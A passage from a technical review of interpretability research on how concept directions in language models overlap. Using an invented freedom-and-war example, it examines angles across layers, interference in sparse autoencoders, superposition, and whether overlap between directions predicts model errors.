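In the unrelated case, the angle moves slightly towards 90 degrees. If this happened at all 11 steps of a 12-layer model, the cosine would shrink from 0.3 to 0.14 and the angle would widen to 82 degrees. For the two directions to converge steadily, something would have to push them together at every layer. Some of the 15 degrees may also be estimation error.

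A pair of concepts could still fit the rotation badly even though the average fit is good. If 47 of 50 concepts followed the rotation perfectly and the other three were each off by 65 degrees, R² would still be 0.93. Oskin does not list his concepts or report the angles between pairs, so his result makes it plausible that angles are stable in general but does not establish that the angle between freedom and war is.

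Oskin's findings partly agree with Henry's. After nine successive turns of 29 degrees, each in an unrelated direction, a concept's direction would have a cosine of about 0.30 with its starting direction, close to Henry's average of 0.285. So individual concepts can turn a long way while the angles between them stay nearly constant. But in GPT-2, which is about the same size as Oskin's models, Henry found an average angular velocity of 0.586, equivalent to 66 degrees per layer. The two researchers used different models and methods, and it is unclear how much of GPT-2's faster movement is common to all its concepts. Fitting a shared rotation to Henry's directions would help to answer this.

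Oskin also compared two models that differed only in the random seed used for training. Even after he aligned their outputs, their directions for the same concept were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than chance. A freedom direction from one model would be useless in the other. Researchers can still compare the angle between freedom and war across models, because rotating the whole space does not change it. This fits Scherbakov and colleagues' finding that which concepts are close is largely the same across model families.

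### How context moves concepts

A word's activation at a single layer can also change with context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied this in 23 models from six families. It recorded each word's activation in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five prompts that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt.

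Words moved by different amounts and in different directions. Across about 1,000 words, the main axis of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements. Hu and colleagues emphasise these differences, but their figures also imply a substantial common movement. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions.

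The common part matters less for concept directions than for raw activations. In the three-dimensional example used earlier, the angle between the freedom direction (2, 1, 2) and the war direction (2, 2, −1) was 64 degrees. If a new context moves the freedom, war and neutral averages by the same amount, subtracting the neutral average removes the shift and the angle doesn't change. But if the context also moves the war average alone by (0, 0, 1), the war direction becomes (2, 2, 0) and the angle falls to 45 degrees. Convergence across contexts therefore depends on how a context moves each concept individually.

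In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report word-level results, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32). More concrete words tended to move in directions closer to the average (−0.21 to −0.41). "Freedom" is abstract, so its displacement would probably stray further from the average than that of a word such as "rifle". But correlations of this size leave most of the variation between words unexplained, and they don't show whether a given context would bring "freedom" and "war" closer together.

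The "shared geometry" of the title refers to agreement between models. For example, Hu and colleagues could predict how a word would move in one model, better than chance, from which words moved similarly in another. This does not mean that the angle between two words stays the same in every context. The study's five prompts are also much simpler than real passages.

### Which angles reach the prediction

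An overlap in the middle of a model affects the output only through what later layers do with it. Oskin converted each attention and MLP contribution into word scores and measured the angle between these and the model's final scores. An angle of 0 degrees would mean that a contribution pushes exactly towards the final prediction.

Attention's contributions stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the final scores at every layer. The MLPs' contributions stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model, then fell to about 55 degrees at the end. On average, the model's final prediction settled into first place at layer 9 of 12, and at 39% of positions it did so only at the last layer.

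Oskin argues that the separation keeps word predictions from blurring together when attention averages information from different positions. To test this, he took the vectors that attention averages and turned them 10 degrees towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. When he removed the averaging but kept the turn, the ratio fell to about 1. This is good evidence that the separation protects the prediction in these models, although Oskin notes that the effect shrinks for larger turns. Contributions at 90 degrees to the final prediction can still raise the scores of other words, but Oskin found that these side effects largely cancel out by the end.

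Even if the angle between freedom and war is small, the two concepts can have opposite effects on the next word. Let r be the direction that raises the score of "independence", and let a be a perpendicular direction that has no effect on it. Suppose freedom is 0.98a + 0.2r and war is 0.98a − 0.2r. They are only 23 degrees apart, but freedom raises the score of "independence" and war lowers it by the same amount. Two nearly perpendicular concepts can also favour the same word. Near the output, the angles between each concept and the candidate words matter more directly than the angle between the concepts.

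The evidence for a shared rotation is also weakest in the last layers. From layer 8 to layer 11, the best single rotation explained only 38% of the change in Oskin's activation vectors, and most of the final state was new content. He measured whole activations over several layers, so his figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.93 for concept directions over one layer. Still, his result means that stable angles in the middle layers are weak evidence of stable angles at the end.

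### Testing a particular pair

Sofroniew and colleagues, whose work Henry cites, provide the closest thing to direct evidence on how relations between concepts change with depth. They studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that their geometry was stable across layers, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Together with Oskin's shared rotation, this finding makes roughly stable angles a better starting assumption than convergence. Both results concern whole sets of concepts, though, so an individual pair could behave differently.

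Henry has released activations for his 17 concepts, which provide much of the data for a better test. The concepts form 136 pairs in each model, and anyone could plot the angle for every pair at every layer. Human reviewers found that many of the contrast sentences for moral valence, causation and deception expressed the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. Leaving out those three concepts would still give 91 pairs with more comparable contrasts. Some of the 91 angles would fall across layers by chance, so a claim about one pair would be stronger if the researcher had named that pair in advance.

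Henry's concepts don't include freedom or war. Authorization and threat severity are perhaps the closest, but they aren't very close, so a curve for freedom and war would need new recordings.

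## When overlapping directions interfere

If the directions for freedom and war overlap, war disturbs the reading of freedom only when war is active, and the size of the disturbance depends on how strongly war is active. The same holds in the other direction. Even the exact angle between the two directions is therefore not enough to determine how much the concepts interfere.

In an invented example from a collection of political speeches, the directions for freedom and "free of charge" have a cosine of 0.6, but only 1% of passages activate both concepts. Freedom and war have a cosine of 0.3, and half of the passages activate both. If every active concept has a strength of 1, the error that one concept in a pair adds to the reading of the other equals their cosine. A simple measure of interference energy is the square of this error multiplied by the chance that both concepts are active in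 the same activation vector (co-activation).

| Invented pair | Cosine | Chance of co-activation | Interference energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom and "free of charge" | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| Freedom and war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

Freedom and war interfere 12.5 times as much as the other pair, although their directions are further apart. Interference also depends on how strongly a concept is active. If war were active at only 0.2, the energy of its effect on the freedom reading would fall to 0.0018, half the value for the other pair.

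This measure ignores the false readings of freedom in passages where only war is active, though a threshold can remove many of them.

### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the angle with how a model's features are used. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

I = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρ × π × M

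Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' unit-length directions, zᵢ and zⱼ are their strengths in a given text, and E is the average over all texts. Effective interference is the product of ρ, the cosine between the two directions, and the average E[zᵢzⱼ]. That average is itself the product of π, the chance that both features are active, and M, the average product of their strengths when they are. If the features for freedom and war have a cosine of 0.3 and are both active in half of the texts, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12.

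Effective interference uses the unsquared cosine, so its values differ from the energies in the table and keep the cosine's sign. At unit strength, it is 0.006 for freedom and "free of charge" and 0.15 for freedom and war. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive, because the overlap makes the combined vector longer, and negative values destructive, because the overlap makes it shorter. For example, 1.0 times the freedom direction plus 0.8 times the war direction has a squared length of 2.12, compared with 1.64 if the directions were perpendicular.

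"Constructive" does not mean helpful here. The overlap in this example is constructive, yet it makes the simple readings of both concepts too high.

The three factors are worth reporting separately because different combinations can give the same effective interference. For example, two pairs of features with the same cosine have equal effective interference if one pair is active together half the time with an average product of 0.02 and the other 1% of the time with an average product of 1. Ivanov and colleagues describe incidental overlap between features that almost never occur together, which has an effective interference near zero however large the cosine is.

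Applying the formula to freedom and war requires each concept's strength as well as its direction. In the example, simple dot products would give strengths of 1.24 and 1.10 instead of the correct 1.0 and 0.8, making their product 70% too high. Dot products are also almost never exactly zero, so a researcher would have to choose a cutoff above which a concept counts as active.

### How the encoder changes the result

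Costa and Tolooshams took their feature strengths from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns many feature directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Its encoder measures the strength of each feature, and its decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds up the results. The encoder can measure a feature along the same direction the decoder uses, in which case the encoder and decoder directions are "tied", or along a separate one. Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction between probe and storage vectors.

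Costa and Tolooshams trained four families of SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions in its residual stream. The families differ mainly in how they choose the active features, and each family had five versions of the encoder. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 to 46 active on each token.

| Encoder | How it can deal with overlap | Variance left unexplained, across families |
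|---|---|---|
| Tied | Make directions perpendicular | 10.0–12.6% |
| Tied, with an offset | Subtract the average error | 8.5–9.1% |
| Tied, with a gain | Scale the reading up or down | 8.7–9.6% |
| Tied, with both | Combine the two | 8.4–9.0% |
| Untied | Read along a separate direction | 8.3–8.8% |

With a tied encoder, any overlap between freedom and war goes straight into the readings. Costa and Tolooshams proved that, when exactly two features are active, a small training step changes their cosine by about

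−2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²,

where η is the step size. For strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, a cosine of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, the cosine falls to about 0.293. This push towards 90 degrees comes only from texts that activate both features, so it is strongest for pairs that often occur together.

The trained SAEs behaved much like this. The total squared overlap among all features rose during training, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Feature pairs that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, and most of the remaining overlap was between features that were rarely active at the same time.

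With an offset, directions can keep some overlap. Suppose half of the passages about freedom also activate war at 0.8. War then adds 0.24 to the freedom reading in those passages and nothing in the others, an average of 0.12. Subtracting 0.12 corrects the average, but the reading is still 0.12 too high when war is present and 0.12 too low when it is absent. A gain of about 0.89 has a similar effect. The SAEs learned offsets and gains close to the predicted values, particularly in two of the four families.

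An untied encoder can reduce interference by reading "freedom" along a direction perpendicular to the decoder direction for "war". In the untied SAEs, features that were often active together tended to have decoder directions with positive cosines, but they barely affected each other's readings. Constructive and destructive interference, added together without regard to sign, equaled 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed vectors. After cancellation, the net interference was 15–25%.

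The language model was the same throughout, so effective interference partly depends on the choice of SAE. Even SAEs of the same design found different features when Costa and Tolooshams changed the random seed. The average cosine between a feature and its closest match in another run ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the family. One SAE's value for freedom and war would therefore be weak evidence about the language model.

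Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B also showed substantial effective interference, but they were all untied, so they could not be used to test the effect of changing the encoder. None of these experiments shows that interference inside an SAE changes what a language model writes.

The features in these SAEs are also active together much less often than broad concepts might be. If 40 of 16,384 features are active on each token, an average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. A co-activation probability of 0.5 is plausible only for concepts as general as freedom and war, in texts chosen for those subjects.

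### Should concepts that occur together be perpendicular?

If overlap does damage only when two concepts are active together, a model can limit the damage by keeping concepts that often occur together perpendicular and letting others overlap. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a toy model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. The features within each set were almost perpendicular, so the overlap was between the sets. When there were too few dimensions for this, correlated features had similar directions, and sometimes they merged into a single direction. On this account, the directions for freedom and war should have a cosine near zero if texts often mention both and the model has enough dimensions.

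Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can be useful for exactly such pairs. Their network for Wikipedia word lists used the same equation as the earlier toy models. Each of its roughly 1.6 million training lists covered a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The rebuilt value for word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference from the other words. If wᵢ has length 1, the word's own signal is complete and interference can only distort it. If wᵢ is shorter, the signal is too weak, and interference from related words can make up the difference.

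If "freedom" and "war" always appear together, the network can give both words the same direction with a length of 0.71. Each word's own signal is then 0.5 and the other word adds 0.5, so both are correctly rebuilt as 1. The two words share one dimension, and their squared weights sum to 1 instead of the 2 needed for separate unit vectors.

A network can save space by storing "war" and "freedom" along one shared direction, but the saving depends on the two words tending to appear together. If "war" appears alone, the network rebuilds both words at 0.5, which is too low for "war" and too high for "freedom". A negative offset can remove the false signal for "freedom", but it also weakens correct signals.

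### When overlap helps

For this arrangement to help, the data must be not only correlated but also close to low-rank, meaning that a few broad patterns account for most of the variation in which words appear. If there are no more patterns than dimensions, a purely linear network can arrange the directions so that interference supplies exactly the missing part of each signal, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU and the offset to remove.

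A network is more likely to rely on sharing when it has few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

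Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours sharing. If 10,000 words each have a unit-length direction, their squared weights add up to 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a linear solution that uses only the 1,000 strongest patterns. Language models are often trained with weight decay, which is one reason to think the mechanism could matter outside toy models.

The clearest example in the Wikipedia data is "Beatles". The network barely rebuilt the word when it was the only one in the input. In real lists, the R² was above 0.5, and interference improved the result in 81% of the lists that contained the word. "Christmas" reached only 0.2 on its own and also benefited from interference in 81% of its lists. When related words appeared without the target word, the offset and ReLU suppressed most of the false signal, but this also weakened the signal for "Christmas" in unusual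 contexts.

Many words still needed filtering, even though overlap could be useful. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted how many overlapping words a decoder could recover with an R² of at least 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear one. Some of those 4,073 may still have benefited from overlap with related words, as "Beatles" did.

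The older and newer results are compatible because they came from different data. Prieto and colleagues point out that the correlated pairs in the earlier toy models had no small set of dominant patterns to exploit. Compressing them in the same way would have made the two members of each pair indistinguishable. Word lists also make sharing easier because every entry is 0 or 1, so if "December" makes "Christmas" likely, it predicts the word's full value. Knowing that a passage mentions war might suggest that it also mentions freedom, but not how strongly.

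In Costa and Tolooshams' SAEs, the overlap between concepts that often occur together depended on the encoder, which suggests a similar compromise. It is therefore hard to predict from co-occurrence alone whether the directions for freedom and war will be close.

Word lists also differ from language models because two words can share a block of 20 paragraphs without ever being active at the same token. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far rather than to predict the next one.

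The Wikipedia network placed even words it rebuilt poorly, with an R² below 0.3, near words with related meanings, so a sensible position in a cluster doesn't guarantee an accurate representation either. Similarly, a direction for freedom could be close to those for liberty and independence but still be a poor guide to whether a text is about freedom.

### Closeness without co-occurrence

Some directions are close for reasons unrelated to how often their concepts appear together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to exploit, yet the network's vectors contained a map of the cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98.

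These coordinates are called value-coding features because each measures a quantity instead of the presence of something. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%.

Freedom and war could be close in the same way if both score highly on a common scale, such as how political a text is. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of concepts matches which concepts are active together. If freedom and war were close but rarely active together, a shared scale could explain their closeness, but so could incidental overlap.

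### Does overlap encode how concepts combine?

Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that non-perpendicular directions are part of how a network computes with concepts, rather than noise from compression. In his example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". He proposes that the same activations hold both the identities of features and the rules for integrating them.

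To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The second network had a linear part, which added up contributions from individual features, and a nonlinear part, which used products of features. Together, the two parts reduced the error by 23%. When he trained both networks jointly, the error was 41% lower than for the SAE alone.

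These improvements are weak evidence for the claim about overlap. In the separately trained version, the linear part supplied about 95% of the correction. A linear correction based on the same features is equivalent to giving each feature a slightly different decoder direction, so it does not require a separate code for combinations of features. Claflin accepts that much larger SAEs might learn some of what the second network captured.

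The joint version also gains little from adding products of features to its linear part. Claflin replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Adding the linear part reduced this change by 50.9%, adding the nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6%, and adding both reduced it by 51.9%.

The joint network did not rely more on overlap either, since its features were about as close to perpendicular as those of the ordinary SAE. The main difference was in the squared lengths of the feature vectors, which formed two groups averaging about 0.05 and 0.37. Claflin found that the shorter vectors contributed relatively more to the added parts, but a vector's length does not determine its angle to other vectors.

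Claflin's most direct evidence for combination comes from one feature of the nonlinear part. Fixing it at different values changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). Changing the linear weights produced no such interaction, which supports his interpretation. However, he chose this feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the test texts. A p-value this low would also arise by chance in about one in 37 tests, so the finding needs repeating with more features and models.

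Concepts surely combine in ways that a simple sum misses. It is still unknown whether the angle between two concepts' directions encodes how the concepts combine. One could test this by checking whether, across many pairs such as freedom and war, the cosine between the two directions predicts the size of their joint effect beyond their separate effects. Claflin's experiments do not include this test.

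### The same overlaps in different models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of overlapping features that recur in two small models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. If overlap were only an accident of training, the pairs should differ between models. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 features each and measured overlap as the cosine between feature directions. To measure similarity in meaning, they had another language model write a short description of each feature, then compared vector representations of the descriptions.

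They kept a pair if its cosine was above 0.4, its meaning similarity was below 0.2, and its descriptions matched those of a pair in the other model with a similarity above 0.5. This left 459,229 pairs. One recurring combination linked locations with data types in programming languages.

Two language models then looked for less obvious connections, such as cause and effect or belonging to the same typical situation. For only 27.7% of the pairs, at least one model found a plausible connection. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues matched each of 3,800 high-overlap pairs with a low-overlap pair that was equally similar in surface meaning. A language model chose the high-overlap pair as the more closely related one 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Overlap therefore carries a little information about relatedness that the descriptions don't.

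The count of 459,229 is harder to interpret. A single SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible pairs, and the threshold for a match between models was fairly loose, so some matches would occur by chance. Similar training text could explain others. Even incidental overlap might recur across models to some extent, because the text determines which concepts rarely appear together. But each concept rarely appears with so many others that two models would seldom overlap it with the same one.

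Gong and colleagues selected these pairs of features by cosine similarity, without requiring both to be active together. A recurring overlap between location and data-type features could therefore cause almost no effective interference in ordinary text, but much more in a program that processes addresses.

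## Do close concept directions predict errors?

An overlap between two features is only a problem if it changes what the model does. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect in tasks that combine several concepts. It measured how close the concepts' directions were and checked whether closer directions predicted more errors.

### The argument and the score

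Lu and colleagues accept that an ideal decoder can recover a few active concepts exactly, but they point out that this guarantee assumes no noise and that a model's next layer may not be an ideal decoder. They therefore expect superposition to lose information in practice, and to lose more when the concepts a task needs have directions that are close together. Their theory doesn't imply that this effect is large. Their upper bound on the extra error from a slightly wrong linear decoder is only 14% higher for two directions with a cosine of 0.3 than for two perpendicular ones (a factor of √1.3).

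They turned the argument into a score, compositional interference (CI):

CI = max over i of (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

S is the set of directions that the task involves, |S| is their number, and aᵢ and aⱼ are two of them. Each direction has a total, which is the sum of its absolute cosines with the others, and CI is the largest total divided by |S|. Suppose a command contains "jump", "left" and "twice", with cosines of 0.3 between "jump" and "left", 0.1 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.2 between "left" and "twice". The largest total is 0.5, for "left", so CI is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

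For two concepts with one direction each, CI is half the absolute cosine. The invented cosine of 0.3 between freedom and war gives a CI of 0.15. (The printed formula does not exclude a direction's cosine of 1 with itself, although the quantity it normalises does. Including it would raise the CI to 0.65 but leave the ranking of pairs unchanged.)

When a concept occupies a plane, CI depends on which two perpendicular directions are used to describe that plane. If freedom has cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 with two such directions in the war plane, CI is 0.7/3, or 0.23. If the same plane is described with one direction along freedom's projection and the other perpendicular to it, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and CI falls to 0.17.

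### Clusters and layers

Activations from prompts with the same format or type of task form clusters, which can dominate the raw cosines. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted each cluster's average from the activations in it. In one of their main experiments, this centring changed the correlation between CI and correct answers from 0.178 to −0.210, so a higher CI went with fewer correct answers.

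A reversal like this is suspicious because the researchers had identified the clusters by looking at plots. But the raw scores also predicted errors among examples from the same pair of clusters. The prediction also worked for the models added later, where the researchers found the clusters with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm.

They chose the layer using a validation set of 10% of the examples. The chosen layer was usually near the middle of the model (layer 13 of 27 in one case), perhaps because the model has to represent the concepts together there. Choosing the layer requires knowing which combined examples the model gets wrong, so the method can predict errors on untested combinations only after someone has tested others from the same task.

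### Commands in an artificial language

SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump left twice", that a model has to translate into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on it from scratch. The models had 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions and saw between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. Each model trained on 100,000 examples, so those that saw fewer distinct commands saw each one more often.

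Models with higher coverage had concept directions that were closer to perpendicular and were usually more accurate. Accuracy on new commands ranged from 17% for the narrowest model at 4% coverage to 99.9% for the widest at 80%. But more varied training could improve the directions and the answers independently, so comparing commands within the same model is more informative. In 21 of the 24 models, commands with a higher CI were less likely to be answered correctly. The three exceptions were all more than 99% accurate, which left few errors to predict. The correlations were weak, with only two stronger than −0.2.

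Long commands are harder and contain more concepts, which could explain this pattern. The trend mostly held among commands of equal length, but it was weaker for the shortest ones, especially those with only two concepts. Many of the errors on these short commands looked like confusion about a single word, such as three jumps for "jump twice". The trend may therefore be a poor guide to pairs like freedom and war, which also involve only two concepts. Each model was also trained only once, with the same random seed.

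### Questions with two steps

The next experiment used questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" A model has to identify George Orwell and then recall when he was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so that a wrong final answer could not come from a missing fact. They then calculated CI from the activations at the last token of the two single-step questions. The 26 question sets included unusual combinations, such as doubling an artist's birth year.

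| Model | Single questions | Questions grouped into bins | Whole question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | −0.855 | −0.61 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | −0.902 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | −0.914 | −0.25 |

All the values are correlations between CI and accuracy. For whole question sets, only the Llama result was statistically significant.

They also measured how well CI identifies failures, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of failures among the questions flagged so far, moving down the list from the highest CI. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's failure rate. CI scored slightly above chance on both models, with 0.836 against a baseline of 0.786 for OLMo-7B and 0.699 against 0.603 for Qwen2.5-14B.

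Within roughly the top 10% of the ranking, accuracy in these two models did not rise steadily as CI fell. One explanation Lu and colleagues offer, but have not tested, is that some of the closest concepts help each other, as related words did in Prieto and colleagues' networks. If so, a very small angle is a less reliable warning of errors than a moderately small one.

### Facts in other languages

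A model can know a fact in English but fail to recall it in Korean. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure to combine two concepts, the fact and the language. They represented the fact as a vector taken from the English question, and the language as a set of perpendicular directions that captured up to 99% of the variation in activations on text in that language (8,000 samples per language in the main experiment). A high CI meant that the fact's vector lay close to those directions.

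The table gives the failure-prediction score for each language, followed by the baseline.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.419 / 0.219 | 0.380 / 0.316 | 0.242 / 0.217 |
| Spanish | 0.509 / 0.326 | 0.607 / 0.472 | 0.349 / 0.243 |
| Russian | 0.495 / 0.331 | 0.870 / 0.717 | 0.575 / 0.400 |
| French | 0.494 / 0.349 | 0.531 / 0.411 | 0.252 / 0.171 |
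| Hungarian | 0.659 / 0.541 | 0.526 / 0.422 | 0.708 / 0.632 |
| Chinese | 0.650 / 0.587 | 0.663 / 0.588 | 0.226 / 0.237 |
| Ukrainian | 0.667 / 0.600 | 0.751 / 0.581 | 0.568 / 0.420 |
| Japanese | 0.697 / 0.610 | 0.412 / 0.398 | 0.372 / 0.309 |
| Vietnamese | 0.715 / 0.628 | 0.903 / 0.829 | 0.713 / 0.567 |
| Korean | 0.769 / 0.710 | 0.635 / 0.528 | 0.550 / 0.422 |

CI beat the baseline in 29 of the 30 cases, though the small gain for Japanese on Llama-2-7B was not statistically significant. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which trained on a lot of Chinese, may recall some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the angle to the English fact would not matter. This is plausible but untested. Qwen failed less often in French and Dutch than in Chinese, and CI still beat the baseline in those languages, so a shortage of errors does not explain the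 exception.

The prediction was less stable for whole topics, such as national capitals in Japanese. On held-out facts, the correlation between a topic's CI and its accuracy was negative in nine of ten languages but significant in only five, ranging from −0.68 for Ukrainian to 0.11 for Vietnamese. In another version of the analysis, Japanese (−0.66) and Russian (−0.59) had some of the strongest correlations, but their correlations on held-out facts were −0.26 and −0.07. Differences this large are not surprising with only 20 topics per language.

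### Why the bins look so convincing

The correlation of −0.855 for Llama is across groups of questions. Averaging within each group removes most of the variation between individual questions, including all the variation that CI doesn't explain.

In an invented example, 1,000 questions are sorted by CI into ten equal groups, and accuracy rises in equal steps from 24% in the highest-CI group to 56% in the lowest. The ten points lie on a straight line, so CI and accuracy are perfectly correlated across the groups. Across single questions, the correlation between CI and correctness is only about 0.21 in size. This resembles the result for Qwen on two-step questions, where overall accuracy was about 40%.

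An item-level correlation of 0.21 means that CI accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right. CI is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will answer a single prompt correctly, but it can still help someone choose which questions to test. In the example, the top group contains 76 failures per 100 questions, compared with 60 in a random sample.

### Does the overlap cause the errors?

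The experiments rule out several simple explanations. CI is computed from the separate parts of a task, so it can't reflect signs of difficulty in the combined prompt. The model could also recall both facts needed for each two-step question. The main multilingual tests compared facts within one language, so differences in difficulty between languages can't explain the pattern.

However, Lu and colleagues measured the angles without changing them, so something else could affect both the angle and the accuracy. For example, facts the model barely knows pass the same filter as facts it knows well. If barely known facts also have less distinct vectors, they could have a higher CI and fail more often without the overlap causing the failures. The baseline was a random ranking, and beating it does not show that CI predicts errors better than a simpler measure, such as how often a fact appears in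 the training text.

Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale. Reading a property from a model's activations ranks near the bottom. Evidence near the top comes from changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. CI falls in between because it predicts behaviour but does not test a change. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) takes the more demanding approach of reducing the overlap and then testing interventions.

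*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to expect overlap to matter. It studies linear classifiers that learn from some combinations of concepts and must then handle all the others. Two yes-or-no concepts, such as freedom and war, have four combinations, and the classifier is trained on three. The paper proves that if the classifier gets all four right, and gives the same probabilities whichever three it was trained on, the two concepts must contribute separate, perpendicular components to the representation.

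Requiring identical probabilities is strict, since a classifier can still answer correctly when the concept vectors overlap somewhat. Suppose the freedom and war vectors have length 1, and each training passage contains neither concept, freedom alone, or both. The classifier with the widest margin then projects each passage's vector onto the freedom direction and reports freedom when the result is above 0.5. For a new passage that contains only war, the result equals the cosine between the two vectors. The classifier is still right if that cosine is 0.3, but it wrongly reports freedom if the cosine is 0.6.

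Uselis and colleagues found partial versions of the predicted structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and accuracy on unseen combinations was higher where more of the structure was present. This is again a correlation, and it comes from image models rather than language models.

### Confusing objects in pictures

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a similar relationship in three models that take images and text: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They showed each model pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular shape, such as a purple heart, was present. Each picture contained between 2 and 40 other shapes.

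They estimated a direction for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape from pictures of single objects. The overlap score for a picture with several objects was the highest cosine between the target's direction and that of any other object in the picture. They then binned the pictures by overlap score and correlated the score with accuracy.

| Model | Correlation when the picture contained the target | Correlation when it did not |
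|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Similar objects made the models miss targets that were present and report targets that were absent. Simple overlap explains only the false reports. If a blue heart adds to the reading for "purple heart", it should make a real purple heart easier to detect. The misses therefore need another explanation, such as competition between the objects.

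These correlations are also bin-level, and in this task the cosine is hard to separate from ordinary resemblance. Combinations sharing a colour or shape had higher cosines than those sharing neither. Sorting the pictures by whether any other object shared the target's colour or shape would probably give much the same result.

In a second task, each model saw 4 to 12 labelled coloured squares and had to choose the one most similar to a given colour. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the logit of the chosen answer and the average logit of the others, then correlated it with the corresponding gap in similarity. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when they measured similarity by the cosine between concept directions, and 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance on a standard colour wheel. These correlations are for single trials, so binning did not inflate them.

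The gap between the two measures was much smaller when predicting which square the model would choose. The cosine did slightly better than the colour wheel for Qwen (74.6% against 72.3%) and Gemma (69.6% against 67.1%), and slightly worse for InternVL (70.9% against 71.6%). Because the task involves judging similarity, a link between the model's choices and the similarity of its own colour directions is less surprising than it would be in other tasks.

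The study also replaced the component along one colour's direction with an equal component along another's. With photographs, the models then reported the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the models use these directions, but it does not test the effect of their overlap, because the angle between the two directions stayed the same.

It also shows that a direction can detect a concept well without being one the model uses. Directions from trained classifiers detected colours almost perfectly, but in Qwen and Gemma they changed the reported colour only 3.7% of the time. A difference of means may therefore be a safer way to find directions for freedom and war, because it resembles the method that worked in all three models.

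### A prompt that combines freedom and war

Lu and colleagues use CI to rank examples within one model and one type of task. A CI of 0.15 therefore means little until it is compared with the CI of other pairs, and it should not be read as a 15% chance of error. If freedom and war ranked near the top in a set of questions with definite answers, we could reasonably expect a modestly higher error rate.

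Even then, the angle between the two broad topics might not be the relevant one. For a question about the capital of the country that won its freedom in a particular war, the two-step method would compare the activations for "Which country won its freedom in that war?" and "What is the capital of that country?", not the general directions for freedom and war. The topic-level results are closer to a comparison of freedom and war, and they were the less stable results.

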